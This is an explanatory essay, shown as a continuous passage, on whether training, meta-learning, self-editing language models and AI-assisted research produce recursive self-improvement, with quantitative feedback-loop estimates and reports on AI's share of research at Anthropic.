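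The same idea correctly predicted the behaviour of transformers, which do change their features. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on 256 rules and adjusted the rules' kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. The transformers began to memorise later when the kurtosis was closer to that of a bell curve, and when it matched exactly, they kept generalising throughout training.

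A network with fixed features has the same kernel before and after training, so gradient descent would favour the same functions at both points. But the trained network contains a procedure for learning in context that the untrained one lacked. In-context learning alone is therefore not evidence that training has changed which functions further gradient descent would favour.

All of these experiments used linear rules and inputs drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, so the result doesn't show that language models learn in context without changing their features. Turnbull and Simon also accept that feature learning makes the process more efficient. By their estimate, a fixed kernel needs about L²d²/2 training inputs to learn the general part. That is about 600 in their small kernel experiment, but 500 billion if L and d are both 1,000.

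### Learning related tasks or learning in general

Quintin Pope conjectured that ordinary gradient descent already makes a network better at learning its task, and he connected this idea to the feature-reuse result. If ordinary training finds useful biases by itself, that could explain why explicit meta-learning doesn't seem to do better. The near-tie that Miranda and colleagues later found on image benchmarks fits this conjecture. The sine-wave and artificial-language experiments don't, because meta-learning's outer loop produced a bias in them that ordinary training did not.

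There is evidence that ordinary training teaches a network to learn in two limited senses. Pretraining can supply features that help gradient descent learn related tasks from fewer examples, and training on sequences can produce a procedure for learning from the input. Both can happen without gradient descent becoming better at learning in general. Kernel measurements on small image networks suggest a narrower change, mostly toward the function the network was trained on. Loss of plasticity is stronger evidence against a general improvement. Dohare and colleagues trained a network on a long series of similar tasks, and it eventually got worse at learning new ones, even though such a series is about as good an opportunity to learn how to learn as ordinary training could offer.

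## Does a changing bias amount to self-improvement?

Within a single task, gradient descent improves its own ability to learn, and the improvement can accelerate for a while. Stronger claims about self-improvement require the gain to carry over from task to task and grow each time, which none of the experiments described so far shows.

### Pope's conjecture

Kernel measurements by Baratin, Ortiz-Jiménez and their colleagues show that a network's kernel adapts to the training labels, so the network can learn an inductive bias from its data. Explicit self-modifying methods, such as meta-learning with an outer loop, try to supply a better bias by other means. Commenting on these measurements in his 2022 roundup, Quintin Pope suggested that if gradient descent already finds good biases for its training data, that "could explain" why these methods did not seem to beat it.

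Pope drew a parallel with people, who rely more on shape as they grow up. People also use different biases for different things, going by shape for animals but by texture for liquids and pastes. He thought it nearly impossible to write such context-dependent biases into an architecture, so a learner would have to get them from data.

He offered this as a conjecture, and it applies only to the task at hand. It doesn't imply that a network becomes better at learning in general or that its progress will speed up without limit.

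Even so, a changing kernel may not always make a network better at learning. According to one abstract in Pope's roundup, it causes most of the overfitting on certain tasks.

Explicit methods might also fail to outperform ordinary training for more mundane reasons. An outer loop runs many inner loops to get one signal about how well the learner learns, so each update takes far more computation. The outer loop also helps only if the ordinary loss doesn't already reward the right bias, which would explain why meta-learning and pretraining performed about equally well on photographs, while meta-learning did much better on sine waves.

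### Four premises

The claim that training turns a network into a self-improving learner needs four premises:

1. Training moves the network's inductive bias toward the target function.
2. The moved bias speeds up learning of that function.
3. The benefit reaches new tasks.
4. A better bias makes the bias itself improve faster.

There is good evidence for the first premise in small image networks and a little in small transformers. The premise fails in the lazy regime, and nobody has yet tracked the kernel's alignment during the pretraining of a large language model.

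The second premise is well supported if "learning" means fitting the training data. Shan and Bordelon showed that the change in the kernel's shape speeds up training more than its growth in size can explain. Whether the network also generalises better depends on whether it has found a real rule.

The third premise is true only for some new tasks. Pretraining helps with related tasks when examples are scarce, and it made RoBERTa more likely to use grammatical rules for labels it had never seen. But LeNet's kernel gained almost entirely along one function, and networks trained on a long series of tasks eventually lost plasticity. A preference for old features can also hurt when the new task needs different ones.

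The fourth premise turns a useful side effect of training into self-improvement, and it needs a more exact test.

### Feedback within one task

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) provide such a test in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They developed it for AI research, but it works for any quantity that affects its own growth. Suppose the quantity rises by 1% while outside inputs stay the same. If its rate of increase then rises by less than 1%, the percentage growth rate gradually falls toward zero. If the rate of increase rises by exactly 1%, growth is exponential. If it rises by more than 1%, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

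A deep linear network passes this test early in training. Take three layers, each of size u, and let the target be β · x, where β has length 1. Once the first layer has turned toward β, the output is u³ β · x, and each layer grows at the rate

du/dt = u²(1 − u³)

While u is small, the last factor is close to 1, so a 1% rise in u raises the rate by about 2%. Each layer's growth strengthens the gradients of the other two.

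If u starts at 0.1, the network's output reaches half of the target at time 9.1. The kernel's initial strength along the target is 3u⁴, or 0.0003. A network that kept this initial kernel would take until about time 2,300 to get that far, so the change in its kernel makes the network learn about 250 times as fast.

But the acceleration stops once the output reaches a quarter of the target. The remaining error, 1 − u³, drives the layers' growth. It shrinks as the network learns, and growth stops when the network has learned the target. Cunningham and colleagues make the same general point about AI progress, that a process can accelerate for a time and then reach a limit.

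### Feedback from one task to the next

A new task gives the linear network new errors to learn from, but this restarts the feedback from a higher level only once. Learning the first target raises the kernel's strength along every other direction from 0.0001 to 1, so the network learns the second target much faster, although a higher learning rate would have had a similar effect. Learning a second target of the same strength leaves the layers no larger than they were after the first, so the third task gets no additional benefit.

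*From Grind to Grasp (2026)* proposes that a system shows recursive gain if the successor it helped to build needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or gets a bigger improvement from the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue along a sequence of systems.

Most of the evidence on networks suggests that the gains shrink. In the formula for the value of pretraining, the benefit approaches a ceiling. Dohare and colleagues came closest to testing repeated gains. In their experiments, accuracy on new tasks sometimes rose over the first few tasks but later fell.

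A more direct test would be to take checkpoints from several stages of pretraining, train each on the same additional data, and measure how much this improves its ability to learn a set of unrelated tasks. If the fourth premise is true, later checkpoints should improve more than earlier ones. If they improve less, the network may still be getting better at learning, but its earlier improvements aren't making later ones larger.

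### Are the effects already in the learning curves?

A learning curve shows how a network's error falls as it gets more data or training. Any self-modification during training has already affected the measured points, so discovering it is arguably no reason to expect faster progress than the curve predicts.

The dog-and-horse network, for example, had a scaling exponent of 0.307, so each doubling of the training set lowers its error by about 19%, if we ignore the minimum error. The network's kernel changed throughout those training runs, so the 19% already includes any effect of that change. Learning that the kernel changed helps explain the 19%, but it gives no reason to expect the next doubling to lower the error by 25%.

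This argument is sound but limited. It shows that the fact that gradient descent modifies the learner does not imply that progress is about to take off, because gradient descent also modified the learner in all the earlier runs.

However, a curve shows only the self-modification that occurred in the measured range. In the three-layer linear network, the output takes more than half as long to reach 1% of the target as it does to reach 50%. Extrapolating from that early stretch would miss the sudden drop in loss that follows. Grokking is a similar case. Knowing the mechanism can help predict such a change and where it will stop.

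The better reply is that a learning curve measured with a fixed task, data source and training method can't show what would happen if the system chose any of these itself. A model that selects its own training examples might move to a different curve, and a better model might select better examples.

Suppose the dog-and-horse network learned to choose examples that are each worth two random ones. Its error would be 19% lower at every training set size, but each further doubling of the set would still cut the error by only 19%, so the curve would shift once and keep the same slope. If the value of each chosen example also doubled whenever the number of examples did, each doubling would cut the error by about 35%. The slope changes in this way only if the system keeps getting better at choosing examples.

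Field-wide trends do break when training methods change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with more use of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's later *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models.

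These results partly support the reply, because past curves did not include the effect of a new method. But people developed the method, so the break isn't evidence that a network's changing bias caused the acceleration. The reply shows that a system with control over its own training could depart from the trend, but not how likely that is.

### Methods that build self-modification in

Some researchers have given networks this kind of control on purpose. The oldest approach is the learned optimiser, a small neural network that replaces a hand-written rule such as Adam. It receives information about another network's gradients and computes the changes to that network's weights. An outer loop trains the optimiser on many tasks.

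Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) took this furthest with VeLO, an optimiser that they trained on thousands of tasks using about 4,000 months of computing time on Google's AI chips. They reported that it needed no tuning and was faster than tuned Adam on their 83 test tasks. It worked less well on models with more than about 500 million weights and on runs longer than about 200,000 steps, which its training had not covered. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) then tested it on an independent benchmark. They found that it did need tuning for each problem and did not reduce the training loss faster than competing optimisers.

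An earlier experiment is closer to the fourth premise. In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (2021), Metz and colleagues started with a population of random optimisers and had them train one another, without any hand-written optimiser. Progress was slow at first, then sped up as the optimisers improved and became better at training one another. This positive feedback extended beyond a single fixed function. But researchers still chose the tasks, the design of the optimisers and the rule for selecting the best ones, and the feedback did not continue without limit.

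*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) lets a language model write its own training data. The method, called SEAL, has two loops:

- In the inner loop, the model reads a new passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of facts that follow from it. It then fine-tunes on that text.
- In the outer loop, reinforcement learning rewards the self-edits that led to better answers after fine-tuning.

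The model had to answer questions about a passage without seeing it again. Fine-tuning on the passage alone gave 33.5% accuracy, and fine-tuning on self-edits gave 39.7% before the outer loop. After two rounds of the outer loop, self-edits gave 47.0%, slightly better than data written by the larger model GPT-4.1. The outer loop had therefore made the model better at writing its own training data, which a stored answer could not do.

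When the model trained with SEAL learned a series of passages, it gradually forgot the earlier ones. Testing each self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds because it required a separate fine-tuning run, and the outer loop needed questions with known answers. The outer loop also ran for only two rounds, too few to tell whether each gain would be larger than the last.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) goes further in theory. It treats a network and its optimiser as a set of nested learning problems, each updating at its own speed. The team used this idea to design Hope, a language model that partly learns its own update rule and has several kinds of memory that change at different speeds. At sizes up to 1.3 billion weights, Hope did better than a standard transformer on tests of language prediction and common-sense reasoning. Those tests measure how good the finished model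 is, not whether it gets better at modifying itself over time.

These methods show that a system can learn to improve parts of its own learning process. In each, the outer objective and the range of allowed changes stay fixed, so the gain can't pass a certain limit unless something outside the loop extends it.

### AI systems that do AI research

An AI system can also contribute to better AI by doing research, such as writing training code, running experiments or finding a more efficient architecture. This changes the training process from outside, unlike a shift in a network's tangent kernel.

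Gradient descent changes what a checkpoint will learn next, whereas research changes how networks are trained from random weights. A successor could therefore start from new random weights and still benefit from improved code and data. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)* likewise notes that recursive improvement need not involve one AI rewriting itself. People, AI agents and automated tests can form the loop together. More work by AI is not enough for such a loop, since improvements from one cycle must also increase the capacity for further improvement.

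Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a way to track how much of the company's research AI performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not operate fully autonomously in any of the measured work.

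This share doesn't say how much faster the research went. Cunningham and colleagues address that question by estimating the strength of the whole feedback loop as a product of three numbers:

loop strength = return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability

The loop sustains its own acceleration if the product of three quantities exceeds 1: the return to research, the effect of better algorithms on capability, and the effect of capability on research productivity. The return to research is estimated at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. The effect of better algorithms is estimated at about 6.5 points on Epoch's capability index. To meet the condition, each additional point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

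Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported that a recent model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. That gives a loop strength of about 0.6, which means the feedback fades. A 10% improvement in algorithms would eventually lead to another of 6%, then 3.6%, and so on, for a total of about 25%.

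Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But 9% is an average over about two years, and they think the effect of each point has been growing. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Later figures suggest that research at Anthropic has sped up considerably. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data and interviewed staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha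 puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, but considers that figure very uncertain.

Cunningham's condition concerns what would happen if outside inputs such as staff and computing power stopped growing, so a faster pace alone does not meet it. The doubled rate could be one stage of a continuing acceleration or a one-time increase from a useful new tool.

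The staff surveys are suggestive but unreliable. Employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research productivity really doubled between the two models, the loop would pass the threshold as long as the models were less than about 4.5 index points apart. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

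Outsiders also can't check much of the assessment. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his reply, in which he also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. By his account, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

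The index mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate the acceleration in other abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate only in such narrow skills. For example, an AI system could keep improving at making training code more efficient without improving as quickly at work that has no clear score. The loop could also stall if AI speeds up only some parts of research. If two necessary steps each take half of the computation and AI eliminates almost all of it in one step, the total falls by just under half, and further progress depends on the other step.
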